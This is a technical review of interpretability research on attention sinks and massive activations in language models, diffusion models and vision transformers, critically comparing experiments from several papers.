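Take a vector with 4,096 entries, as in Llama 2 7B, and suppose that two of them are 2,500 and −1,500 and the rest have size 0.5. After normalisation, the two large entries are about 55 and −33, while the others have shrunk to 0.011. Without the two large entries, the others would have been about 1. The word's own content is now about 90 times weaker, and the heads receive almost the same vector whatever the word was. (A learned scale then adjusts each dimension, and in Llama 3.1 8B it brings the outliers back to an ordinary size, but the rest of the vector stays close to zero.)

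A fixed vector gives each head a fixed key, but not necessarily a short value vector. The normalised vector at the first token is as long as any other, so a head's value vector there is short only if its value matrix maps the normalised vector's direction to nearly zero. The mutual reinforcement that Guo and colleagues described would push training towards such a matrix.

The size of the massive activations may also keep the sink stable during training. Suppose an update changes the first token's vector by a small amount $\delta$. The part of $\delta$ that points along the vector has no effect after normalisation, and the part at right angles to it, $\delta_\perp$, changes the normalised vector by about

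$$\frac{\delta_\perp}{r}, \qquad r = \frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt d}$$

A vector 100 times as long therefore turns only a hundredth as far. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* suggests that this gives heads throughout the network a steady target while their matrices are still changing.

The large values could interfere with the model's choice of the next word. However, the unembedding matrix, which converts the final vector into a score for each word, is much less sensitive to some directions in the residual stream than to others. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) calls signals in the least sensitive directions "dark" and filters them out of MLP outputs and the residual stream to test whether they are just noise. Barbero and colleagues cite the study for showing that specific subspaces are responsible for sinks. A sink signal in a dark direction could be very large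 without directly favouring any word.

### The circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 recognises the first token differently. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so the first position is marked before any attention takes place. It also adds a learned constant, the query bias $b_Q$, to every query in a head. Leaving out terms that are the same for every token $j$, which the softmax ignores, the score depends on

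$$(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) + b_Q \cdot (W_K x_j)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the current token $i$. If it is large for the first token, every token in the text tends to attend there.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that the smallest GPT-2 creates its sink from the first token's position vector. The first layer's MLP turns this vector into one with extreme values in dimensions 138, 378 and 447. The key matrices then map the result to a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias. The keys for all other positions tend to point away from the query bias.

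To test each part, they altered the model while it processed 300 pieces of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. In layers 4 to 11, they measured the average attention that tokens in the second half of each piece gave to the first token. If attention were spread evenly, the first token would get about 3%.

| Change | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the first token's word embedding to zero | 56.1% |
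| Give the first token the second position's vector | 1.7% |
| After the first MLP, swap the processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 3.5% |
| After the first MLP, swap the raw position vectors instead | 55.7% |
| Remove the query biases | 25.1% |
| Remove the effect of the three extreme dimensions on the keys | 36.7% |
| Remove the effect of three random dimensions on the keys | 56.3% |
| Skip all MLPs | 28.3% |

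The sink depends almost entirely on the first position's vector, and changing the word there has no effect. The third row is hard to reconcile with the causal-mask account, because a first token given the second position's vector still attends only to itself, yet it receives almost no attention from later tokens. GPT-2 evidently learned to identify the first position by its vector instead of by the effect of the mask.

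Removing the query biases leaves 25.1%, still far above an even share, so other parts of the model must contribute to the sink, as Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge. Skipping all MLPs is less informative because it also damages almost everything else in the model.

An earlier analysis of the same model, which Ran-Milo and colleagues describe as especially close to theirs, tested the largest of the extreme dimensions directly. On a single short prompt, raising the first token's value in dimension 447 by 0.1 after normalisation increased attention to that token in 99.9% of all heads and positions from layer 4 to layer 11, and lowering it had the opposite effect. In the middle layers, the first token's key was shorter than the other keys, but it got high scores because the queries pointed towards it and away from the other keys.

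Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that no single one of these parts is necessary for a sink. Many models with strong sinks have no query bias, and sinks also occur in models without MLPs or without any position encoding. In a model without position encoding, the causal mask may be the only thing that distinguishes the first token. They conclude that no single circuit produces sinks in all models, which seems right. The P0-Sink Circuit doesn't generalise fully even among models that use RoPE. It takes two layers in Llama 3.1 8B, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that massive activations first appear in the seventh layer of Qwen3 8B.

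### Position or token identity

A model can also recognise the first token by its identity, if that token is always the same. Barbero and colleagues tested this by training models with about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens and varying only how they packed documents into training samples. They then measured the sink rate and the loss on held-out text, with and without BOS.

| BOS in training | Test input | Sink rate | Loss |
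|---|---|---|---|
| None | Text only | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Always first in the sample | BOS and text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Always first in the sample | Text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Before each document, with attention limited to that document | BOS and text | 83.33% | 2.67 |
| Before each document, with attention limited to that document | Text only | 50.24% | 2.68 |

The model trained without BOS makes a sink of whatever token comes first, so a sink doesn't require a special token. The model always trained with BOS first makes a sink only of BOS. Without BOS, the first token still attends only to itself but gets almost no attention from later tokens, so being first is not enough in this model. Training seems to make a sink of whatever reliably marks the start, whether that is a position or a particular token.

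The model in the last two rows appears to have learned both. Some of its training samples probably began mid-document, without a BOS token, so it couldn't always rely on one.

A loss of 7.56 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,900, compared with 15 for a loss of 2.69. The missing sink may not be the only cause of the high loss, since this model had never processed a text without BOS. The sink rate is a poor guide to the loss in the other cases. A fourth model, trained with attention limited to each document but without BOS, had a sink rate of only 28.23% and a loss of 2.67, as low as any in the table.

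Full-sized models differ in the same way. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* removed BOS from texts of up to 64 tokens. The sink rate fell only from 93.69% to 89.40% in Llama 3.1 8B, but from 87.45% to 1.87% in Mistral 7B. Yet Mistral's loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, while Llama's rose from 2.66 to 2.79.

The paper attributes Mistral's dependence on BOS to training with a sliding window, which leaves BOS outside the window in long texts, and suggests that the model found other ways to switch heads off. But Barbero and colleagues' small model became just as dependent on BOS without a sliding window, so training with BOS always first may be enough to explain the dependence. The sink rate also counts only attention to the first position, so it would miss a sink elsewhere. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in Mistral 7B on punctuation and common words as well, and without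 BOS, its heads may attend to one of those tokens instead.

### When sink heads appear in training

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE through their published checkpoints. All three have about a billion active parameters, and OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP parameters for each token. Xu ran the models on sequences of 256 random tokens and classified each head by the type of token it favoured most. A head counted as a sink head if it gave the first token at least 30 times as much attention as a uniform baseline would, or roughly a tenth of its total attention. This threshold is much lower than the 0.3 used for the sink rate.

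| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| Sink heads reach 10% of all heads | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| Sink heads reach 50% of all heads | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |
| Share of sink heads at the end of training | 57.8% | 80.9% | 75.8% |

Most sink heads appear long after the first induction heads. This fits Guo and colleagues' small model, in which the sink kept growing after predictions were nearly optimal. It also makes sense on the no-op account, since a position to attend to when a head's function isn't needed is most useful once the head has a function. The order is less clear in Pythia, where the earliest sink heads and induction heads appear at the same checkpoint.

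OLMo's share of sink heads jumped from 7.4% to 70.3% between two of the checkpoints that Xu examined, while OLMoE's rose gradually on the same training data. Xu attributes this difference to architecture. That may well be right, but there is only one training run of each model, and the checkpoints are too far apart to show how sudden the jump was.

In all three models, the number of sink heads grew, and no sink head stopped being one. Some induction heads lost their function and became sink heads. In Pythia, zeroing a group of these heads soon after they formed lowered accuracy on an induction task by 10.2 percentage points. By the end of training, when they attended mainly to the first token, zeroing them made no significant difference to accuracy on the task. Xu didn't test whether they still had any other function.

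Sink heads first appeared in the middle layers and spread outwards. The first two layers had none at any checkpoint, and Xu concludes that the architecture itself prevents sinks there. The Llama results in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* suggest a narrower explanation, that these layers lack sinks when the input has no BOS token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sink rate with BOS is about 37% in the first layer and 99% in the second, but it is practically zero in both without BOS. We calculated these rates from the ones the paper gives for all layers, all but the first, and all but the first two.

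Xu's random sequences contained no BOS, so those models had to compute which token was first, which takes at least a layer or two. A model that can identify BOS by its embedding can attend to it in the first layer. For example, the apostrophe head that Barbero and colleagues found in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends to BOS by default.

BOS also makes sinks form faster. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* reports training models of about a billion parameters with and without it. After 20 billion tokens, the sink rate was 36% with BOS and 10% without. After 100 billion, it was 77% with BOS and 80% without. The paper suggests that two uses of the first token conflict when there is no BOS. The token has to serve as a sink, but the model also needs its content to predict the second word. BOS is the same in every text, so the best prediction after it never changes.

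### Sinks without massive activations

In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues presented massive activations as the cause of concentrated attention. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that the two occur together mainly because of how current models normalise their vectors. They report that rearranging the normalisation steps can suppress massive activations while keeping the sinks, and that a model can lose either without getting worse at predicting text. Guo and colleagues' smallest models also had sinks but no massive activations.

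These findings are consistent with the collapse that Sun, Chen and colleagues saw when they set the massive activations to zero. A model trained without massive activations can learn to mark its sink in another way, but a trained model whose keys and queries already rely on them will fail when they are removed.

One such way is to reserve part of the residual stream for the first token. Force-sink Masking, a method from *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, restricts the first token to a small set of dimensions and all other tokens to the rest. The model can then tell the first token from the others in every layer, and it doesn't need large values to hide that token's content. With the highest of three learning rates, the sink rate after 20 billion tokens was 76%, compared with 33% for an ordinary model. The method also suppressed outliers in the residual stream. This suggests that a sink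 needs a vector that heads can easily distinguish, and that massive activations are only one way to produce it.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also argue that massive activations act like extra parameters for the whole model, while sinks adjust the output of individual heads and bias some of them towards nearby tokens. This role for sinks is compatible with their use as a resting position. A head that gives most of its attention to the sink and the rest to recent tokens still adds a small amount of local information, so it is not a complete no-op.

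*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* also separates the roles of sinks and massive activations. It argues that sinks limit how much ordinary tokens mix with one another, while massive activations limit how much the sink token mixes with the rest. In one intervention that fully suppressed massive activations, removing the sink token's value vector brought the sinks back. A likely reason is that attention to an ordinary first token adds that token's content to the output of every head that uses it as a sink. Massive activations prevent this by hiding the content, and removing the value vector prevents it directly.

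## Diffusion language models and vision transformers: sinks without a causal mask

Masked diffusion language models and vision transformers have no causal mask to single out the first token. As in BERT, every token can attend to every other, so any sinks in these models must have another cause.

### How a masked diffusion model writes text

A masked diffusion model learns much as BERT does, by guessing tokens hidden behind a mask token, but the share of hidden tokens, $\tau$, varies and can be as high as the whole text. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, use a loss of the form

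$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde x)\right]$$

where $\tilde x$ is the partly masked text and $x_i$ is a hidden token. Dividing by $\tau$ keeps heavily masked texts from dominating the loss.

To answer a prompt, the model starts with a row of mask tokens. At each step it predicts all the masked tokens at once, keeps the highest-confidence predictions and leaves the other positions masked. The input to every head therefore changes from step to step, even at positions before the newly filled ones.

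*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* examines three models. LLaDA-8B was trained from scratch as a diffusion model, and MMaDA-8B builds on it and also handles images. Dream-7B started as an ordinary left-to-right model and may have inherited its sinks from that model, so LLaDA is a cleaner test of whether sinks form without a causal mask.

### Where the sinks form and how they move

LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA all have sinks, but often in the middle or near the end of the text. In LLaDA, a sink typically stays in one place for several steps and then disappears, and new sinks form further right as the model fills in the text block by block. Dream's sinks often start at the rightmost mask token and move left. MMaDA has fewer sinks, and they mostly stay where they are. In LLaDA's deepest layers, some heads have two sinks at once, one for the masked tokens and one for the rest.

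LLaDA's sinks fall mainly on whitespace (37%) and mask tokens (37%). The shares are 9% and 32% in Dream, and 18% and 17% in MMaDA. The mask shares don't show that sinks favor mask tokens. The models generated 128 tokens in 128 steps, so on average about half of the positions being generated held a mask. LLaDA's 37% for whitespace is stronger evidence of a preference, because whitespace tokens are surely much rarer than that.

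These sinks can also be weak. The paper requires a sink's average attention to exceed that of the other tokens by 3. Attention weights lie between 0 and 1, so their averages can't differ by that much, and the 3 presumably refers to totals or percentages. Under either reading, a token in a 128-token text qualifies with 3 or 4% of the attention, far below the 30% threshold used for the sink rate.

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, also found moving sinks in LLaDA and Dream. In each layer, these tokens together absorbed less attention than BOS alone did in Llama and Qwen. Most were punctuation, formatting or other structural tokens, and only about 2% were mask tokens. Dai and colleagues averaged attention over all heads in a layer before identifying sinks, which would hide any sink that only a few heads use. Different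 prompts could also account for some of the gap.

They also measured why the sinks get high scores. A score depends on the lengths of the query and key and on the angle between them. After about layer 20, the lengths lower the sinks' scores, which are high only because the sinks' keys align well with the queries. GPT-2's first token also has a short key that aligns well with the queries in the middle layers.

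### Accuracy without the sinks

*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* tests how much the models depend on their sinks by blocking attention to the strongest ones in every head. At each step, it uses the attention from the previous step to choose which tokens to block. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Sinks blocked | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
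| Dream-7B | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| LLaDA-8B | 76% | 75% | 73% | 55% |
| MMaDA-8B | 54% | 53% | 54% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Blocking one sink cut Llama's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 66% to zero, but did not lower any diffusion model's score. The paper puts the loss from blocking one sink at under 1% for all the diffusion models, but Dream dropped three points on GSM8K. It also describes the damage from blocking ten sinks as mostly limited to MMaDA, although LLaDA lost 21 points. Even so, blocking one sink hurt Llama far more than it hurt any of the diffusion models.

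The researchers suggest that a diffusion model tolerates losing a sink because it fills in only its most confident guesses at each step, so it can postpone the tokens that the loss affects most. They didn't test this. Weaker sinks could also explain much of the difference from decoder models, because blocking a weak sink raises the other attention weights far less. When a head has several possible sinks, another can also replace the blocked one.

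The comparison between Llama and the diffusion models is also not quite even, because the researchers used different methods to choose which sinks to block. For Llama, they used only the last token's attention. For the diffusion models, they relied on the previous step, so a sink that has just moved isn't blocked. The result shows that the diffusion models don't depend on any one sink token, but they may still need a sink of some kind.

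### A sink token for diffusion models

Zhang and colleagues compared the value vectors of 10,000 sink tokens with those of 10,000 other tokens in each of two models. The average length was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. The paper says sinks consistently have the shortest value vectors, but averages over many tokens don't show that every sink does. The sink averages are also well above zero, so a head that attends to a typical sink still writes something, though less than usual. However, the paper averages each token's length over all heads, including those that don't use it as a sink, and the vectors may be much shorter in the heads that do.

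They argue that the constant movement of sinks makes generation unstable, so they add a token to serve as a permanent sink. This token can attend only to itself, while all other tokens can attend to it, like the first token in a decoder with a causal mask. Because the token receives no information from the text, its value vectors are the same for every input and at every step.

Zhang and colleagues trained models with and without this token. The table gives the average score on eight tests of reasoning, reading and maths.

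| Model | Training tokens | Without sink token | With sink token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, started from Qwen2.5 | 30 billion | 40.6 | 45.8 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, started from Qwen2.5 | 100 billion | 53.9 | 55.4 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, from scratch | 100 billion | 34.4 | 39.9 |

However, the smaller Qwen-based model's score on SIQA, a test of social reasoning, fell from 40.3 to 37.8. The gain was also much smaller in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had more parameters and more training than the other Qwen-based one, so it's unclear whether the token would still help a model the size of LLaDA.

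The variations are more informative about what the token does. They all use the smaller Qwen-based model, and their scores are averages over five of the tests.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| No sink token | 38.7 |
| One at the start | 46.8 |
| One at the end | 46.6 |
| Two | 46.5 |
| Four | 46.2 |
| One at the start, with its value vectors fixed at zero | 46.9 |

The last row is the best evidence here for a no-op. A token whose value vector is zero can affect the other tokens only through the softmax denominator, so the denominator accounts for the whole gain in this small diffusion model. The StreamingLLM experiments couldn't isolate this effect.

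That doesn't establish that movement was the problem. The added token is fixed in place, but it is also always available and carries no content, and either property could explain the improvement. Testing a sink token that changed position at every step would help separate these explanations. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* suggests that movement may instead help these models keep track of long texts, but doesn't test that either.

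### High-norm patches and registers

A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of small square patches and treats each one as a token. It usually adds a [CLS] token to represent the whole image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues noticed bright spots in the attention maps of several such models, often on plain background. In the largest version of DINOv2, a model that Meta trained on images without labels, about 2% of the patches had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These vectors emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training.

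Darcet and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on single patch vectors to see what information the vectors held.

| Task | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet category | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

A high-norm patch contains less information about its own position and pixels than an ordinary patch, but much more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model finds patches that add little information, discards their content and reuses them as working memory. They therefore added a few learned tokens, called registers, that the model can use during processing and discards at the end. The high-norm patches disappeared. On a benchmark for locating objects without labels, DINOv2's score rose from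 35.3 to 55.4, though the score of OpenCLIP, which learns from images and captions, fell slightly.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, reproduced the main results for DINOv2 but found that some didn't generalise. Small models can have high-norm patches too. In one DINOv2 model, a patch drew heavy attention without having a high norm. In PVT, which reduces the resolution of the image in stages, the position of a high-norm patch could be recovered perfectly from its vector.

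The working-memory account could be compatible with a no-op even though these patches hold a lot of information, because what heads take from a token can differ from what it holds, as with [SEP] in BERT. Darcet and colleagues noticed that in OpenCLIP the unusual patches stood out in plots based on keys and queries but not values. The value matrices seemed to filter out the directions that made the patches unusual. They judged this by eye and left further investigation for later work.

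### What heads take from the patches

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high-norm patches in OpenCLIP to a few MLP neurons. They could move the high-norm vector to any patch by copying the neurons' highest activation there and setting their activations to zero everywhere else. When the vector moved, the attention moved with it. They could also move the vector to an extra blank token, which then worked as a register without retraining.

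CLIP can misidentify an object if a misleading word is written on it. Such attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time, but only 7.5% once the researchers had moved the high-norm vectors onto the words. This confirmed that patches with high-norm vectors lose their local content.

Jiang and colleagues also silenced the neurons altogether, and OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each head one constant key and one constant value, both averaged over 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3%. For this task, at least, heads need something to attend to, but its key and value can be the same for every image. Replacing Llama's massive activations with their averages was similarly harmless.

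Sinks are less uniform in DINOv2. Fesser and colleagues found two groups in its largest version. In early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens. In deeper layers, other sinks were broadcasts, whose value vectors were of ordinary length and were copied by the heads to every token.

They also changed the value vectors, which the BERT studies had not done. Setting the short ones to zero made little difference to the model's final patch vectors, but giving those sinks an ordinary value, or blocking attention to them, was disruptive. Both results are expected if attention to these sinks acts as a no-op. In the broadcast group, removing the sink's contribution did matter. Registers took over both functions, though most sinks on registers had short values.

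A model with several spare tokens may divide these functions among them. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of image generators, reports that a classifier could identify the image category only about 2% of the time from the registers with the longest vectors, but about 90% of the time from some others. In these models, the strongest sinks hold little information about the image, unlike the high-norm patches in DINOv2.

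### A comparison with BERT's [SEP]

Of the sinks' features, their small contribution to the attention output carries over most clearly to models without a causal mask. [SEP] in BERT, the moving sinks in LLaDA and Dream, and many of the sinks in DINOv2 all have short value vectors. The broadcast sinks are an exception, so heavy attention to a token in a vision transformer isn't enough to identify a no-op.

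Sinks in diffusion language models and vision transformers also tend to form on tokens whose own content the model can do without, such as separators, whitespace or plain background. But these tokens may not stay low in content, because they can go on to store information about the whole input.

Without a causal mask, attention sinks aren't fixed at the start of the sequence as they are in decoder language models. Their location seems to depend on which tokens a model can easily recognise and do without. In BERT, [SEP] is always available. Zhang and colleagues argue that diffusion models lack a comparable token, which would explain why their sinks move. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt stays visible throughout generation and contains formatting tokens that never change. MMaDA often uses these tokens as sinks, but LLaDA rarely does.

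Learned position vectors can still tie a sink to one place. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that, during debugging, a robot controller's attention kept landing on the same few squares of the camera image. The position vector for one of these squares had a length of 313, compared with an average of 22. A learned position vector also marks the sink at GPT-2's first position, but here the sink could be anywhere in the grid.

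Vision transformers also resemble BERT in how the sink changes with depth. Fesser and colleagues found that in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, early layers use [CLS] as the sink and deeper layers use patches, much as BERT shifts from [CLS] to [SEP]. [CLS] may be less suitable as a sink in later layers because, in both kinds of model, it has to collect information for the final output.

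## Gemma and Llama 3.1: sinks as a limit on mixing between tokens

The no-op account describes what a head does when it attends to a sink, but not why a trained model leaves so many heads idle. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they slow over-mixing, in which the tokens' vectors become too similar to be useful. Too much attention would cause this, since attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens.

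Barbero and colleagues conclude that sinks must do something important, because they are widespread and emerge from ordinary training without anyone designing them into the models. That is a good reason to look for a benefit, but training can also produce side effects. In Guo and colleagues' small model, the sink kept growing long after it had stopped improving the predictions.

### Two kinds of collapse

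Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares over-mixing to stirring paint, where the colours first form swirls and then merge into one. Each round of attention averages the vectors, and repeated averaging brings them closer together.

Barbero and colleagues distinguish two forms of collapse. Let the rows of $V^{(L)}$ be the vectors of $n$ tokens after $L$ layers, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of ones. Rank collapse occurs when

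$$\left\| V^{(L)} - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top V^{(L)} \right\|_F < \Delta$$

for some small $\Delta$. The left side is the combined distance of all the tokens from their average. The name is slightly misleading, as Barbero and colleagues acknowledge, because the matrix can keep its full rank however small the distance becomes.

Representational collapse concerns only the last two tokens:

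$$\left\| v_n^{(L)} - v_{n-1}^{(L)} \right\|_2 < \Delta$$

Here the last two tokens are the same word, and the text before them grows longer. If the two tokens' vectors become almost equal, a decoder can hardly distinguish text that ends with that word once from text that ends with it twice.

Rank collapse implies representational collapse, because two tokens within $\Delta/2$ of the average are within $\Delta$ of each other. The reverse doesn't hold, because two tokens can coincide while the rest stay apart. Rank collapse depends mainly on the model's depth, while representational collapse depends mainly on the length of the text.

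In a network made only of attention layers, the tokens' distance from their average shrinks exponentially with depth. Residual connections and MLPs counteract this, but a toy example shows how the problem can persist. Suppose every layer adds the tokens' average to each token. The differences between tokens stay the same while the average doubles, so after ten layers the differences are about a thousandth of their original size relative to the average. If each token instead gives 80% of its attention to a sink with a value vector of zero, the average grows by only 20% per layer, and after ten layers the relative differences are still 16% of their original size.

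### The sensitivity bound

To measure mixing, Barbero and colleagues ask how much a small change to token $i$ at the input alters the vector of token $j$ after $L$ layers. Their Theorem 3.2 gives an upper bound:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{k} \bar a^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\, \bar a^{(L-1)}_{k_{L-1},k_{L-2}} \cdots\, \bar a^{(1)}_{k_1,i}, \qquad \bar a^{(\ell)}_{ij} = \sum_h a^{(\ell,h)}_{ij} + \delta_{ij}$$

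The constant $C$ limits how strongly any layer can amplify a change. The term $\delta_{ij}$ equals one if $i=j$ and zero otherwise, and represents the residual connection. (The theorem divides it by the number of heads, but the proof leads to the form shown here.)

The sum runs over every path from $i$ to $j$. In each layer, a change can move to a token that attends to its current position, or stay where it is in the residual stream. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it.

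BOS can attend only to itself, so a change in another token can't reach it. Attention to BOS therefore doesn't spread that change, and it leaves less attention for tokens that could spread it. If every head gives BOS 80% of its attention and keeps the ratios between its other weights, a path with one step between tokens has a fifth of the weight it would have with no attention to BOS. The fraction is 1/25 for a path with two steps and 1/125 for one with three.

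Sensitivity may not fall when its upper bound does. The bound also treats attention weights as fixed, although changing a word can change how much attention other tokens receive. Because the bound doesn't depend on the length of the sink's value vector, a sink with a long but constant value vector would lower it as much as one with a short value vector. Over-mixing alone therefore doesn't explain why sinks have short value vectors.

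Barbero and colleagues predict stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The prediction about size follows fairly naturally, because more layers and heads allow more paths. But each head's weights sum to one at any text length, so the sum over paths, added up over all starting tokens, is always $(H+1)^L$ for $L$ layers with $H$ heads each. A longer text spreads this total over more tokens, so the prediction about length relies more on Veličković and colleagues' result that attention becomes more diffuse as texts grow.

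### One changed word in Gemma 7B

To test the idea in a trained model, Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare, which kept the number of tokens the same, and compared Gemma 7B's vectors for the two versions throughout the network. The change affected the other tokens' vectors much more when the prompt had no BOS. In the four heads they plotted, attention was also spread much more evenly across tokens when BOS was absent.

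They also asked Gemma to add up increasingly long lists of numbers. At the final layer, the token vectors were further from their average with BOS than without it, and the gap grew with the length of the prompt. This supports the hypothesis, but the distance also depends on the vectors' lengths, so it can be larger even if their directions don't differ more.

Both experiments run the model under conditions it was not trained for. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with BOS always first, and it predicted text very badly without BOS. Gemma may malfunction in a similar way, and a malfunctioning model could be more sensitive to a changed word for several reasons.

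Removing BOS necessarily increases mixing somewhat if no new sink forms, because the other tokens then receive the attention that BOS had. The experiments show that BOS limits mixing in the trained model, but not that training produced the sink for this purpose, or that a model trained without sinks would mix too much.

### Training on longer texts

The context-length experiment is more informative because it changes the training itself. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying the length of the training samples but keeping the number of tokens per step constant. Models trained on longer samples developed far more sinks, and those trained on 128-token samples had almost none. No model had sinks at first, but they then generally appeared faster with longer samples, until the rate levelled off.

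Their model with attention limited to each document has a low sink rate, which fits this pattern because the limit also shortens the text a token can attend to.

All the models in the length experiment reached similar losses. Barbero and colleagues take this as another sign that capable models may need sinks as their contexts grow. But the experiment didn't include a model trained on long samples and prevented from forming sinks, so it can't show whether such a model would perform worse.

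Another explanation is that a sink harms a smaller share of the predictions in a longer sample. If samples start in the middle of a document, turning the first token into a sink hides content that the model needs to predict the second token. This affects one of 127 predictions in a 128-token sample, but one of 2,047 in a 2,048-token sample. Training might therefore favour sinks in longer samples even if over-mixing were not a problem. Repeating the experiment with a fixed BOS token would help separate the two explanations, because BOS has no content to lose.

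The hypothesis also can't cover every sink. Guo and colleagues' one-layer model had a clear sink, although a single layer can't mix tokens repeatedly.

### Strong sinks in Llama 3.1

To test the prediction about size, Barbero and colleagues compared three Llama 3.1 models on the first 64 tokens of 170 texts. They counted only heads that gave BOS more than 80% of their attention on average, a much stricter threshold than the usual 30%. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

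| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Sink rate at 0.8 | Heads per layer below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 45.97% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 73.49% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 78.29% | 28 |

The sink rate rises with size, as predicted. (The paper's introduction also gives almost 80% as the share of attention that BOS receives in the largest model, and refers to this analysis. But 78.29% is a share of heads, and by itself implies only that BOS receives at least 63% of all attention.)

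These models differ in depth, width and number of heads, so comparing them can't show which of these matters. The 70B model has twice as many heads per layer as the 8B model, but about the same number below the threshold. That would also happen if a layer could use only a limited number of heads and the additional ones were mostly spare. Training models that differ only in depth would test the over-mixing explanation more directly.

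### Short training texts and BERT

The near absence of sinks at 128 tokens is hard to reconcile with results from BERT. Clark and colleagues used inputs of at most 128 tokens and found that [SEP] received more than half of the attention in the middle layers. The length of BERT's training sequences doesn't resolve the conflict, because Devlin and colleagues used 128 tokens for 90% of the training steps and 512 for the remaining 10%. BERT-base, with about 110 million parameters, is also close in size to the small decoders.

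Several differences could explain the contrast, but Barbero and colleagues' experiments don't test them. BERT's 900,000 steps on short sequences, at 256 sequences per step, covered about 29 billion tokens, nearly six times as many as each small decoder received. Barbero and colleagues suspect that longer training would sharpen the sinks in their models, and Xu found that most sink heads in billion-parameter decoders appear late in training. BERT's final steps, on 512-token sequences, could also have strengthened its attention to [SEP], but testing this would require checkpoints from before and after that stage.

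The available tokens also differ. BERT always has [SEP], which carries no word the model has to preserve, whereas a decoder without a fixed BOS has to give up an ordinary token to serve as the sink. This difference seems likely to be part of the answer, since always placing BOS first raised the sink rate in the packing experiment. A decoder trained on 128-token samples with a fixed BOS would be a fairer comparison with BERT.

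BERT may also mix its tokens more, because every token can attend to all the others. In a 128-token text, each token can average over 128 tokens, compared with about 64 on average in a decoder. But [SEP] can receive information from the text, so attention to it doesn't drop out of the sensitivity bound as attention to BOS does. Attention to [SEP] limits mixing only if heads take little from it, as Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements suggest they do.

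Over-mixing could therefore still be a factor in BERT, but sample length alone doesn't determine whether sinks form. The simpler idea that a head needs somewhere to attend when its function doesn't apply covers both cases without requiring a minimum sample length.

### Compressed middle layers

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) connects sinks to another pattern in decoders, in which the vectors of a text appear to occupy far fewer directions in the middle layers than in the early and late layers. Barbero and Arroyo also worked on this study, which develops the over-mixing hypothesis more than it offers a rival explanation.

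The study measures compression by the singular values $\sigma_j$ of the matrix whose rows are the tokens' vectors:

$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

This entropy is low when one direction accounts for most of the total squared length. Let $M$ be the squared length of the BOS vector, $R$ the total for all the other tokens, and $\alpha$ the fraction of $R$ that lies along the direction of BOS. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that

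$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

This is because $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest total squared length along any single direction, and the total along the BOS direction is $M + \alpha R$. If a text has 100 tokens and the BOS vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, a single direction accounts for at least 99% of the total squared length, even if $\alpha$ is zero.

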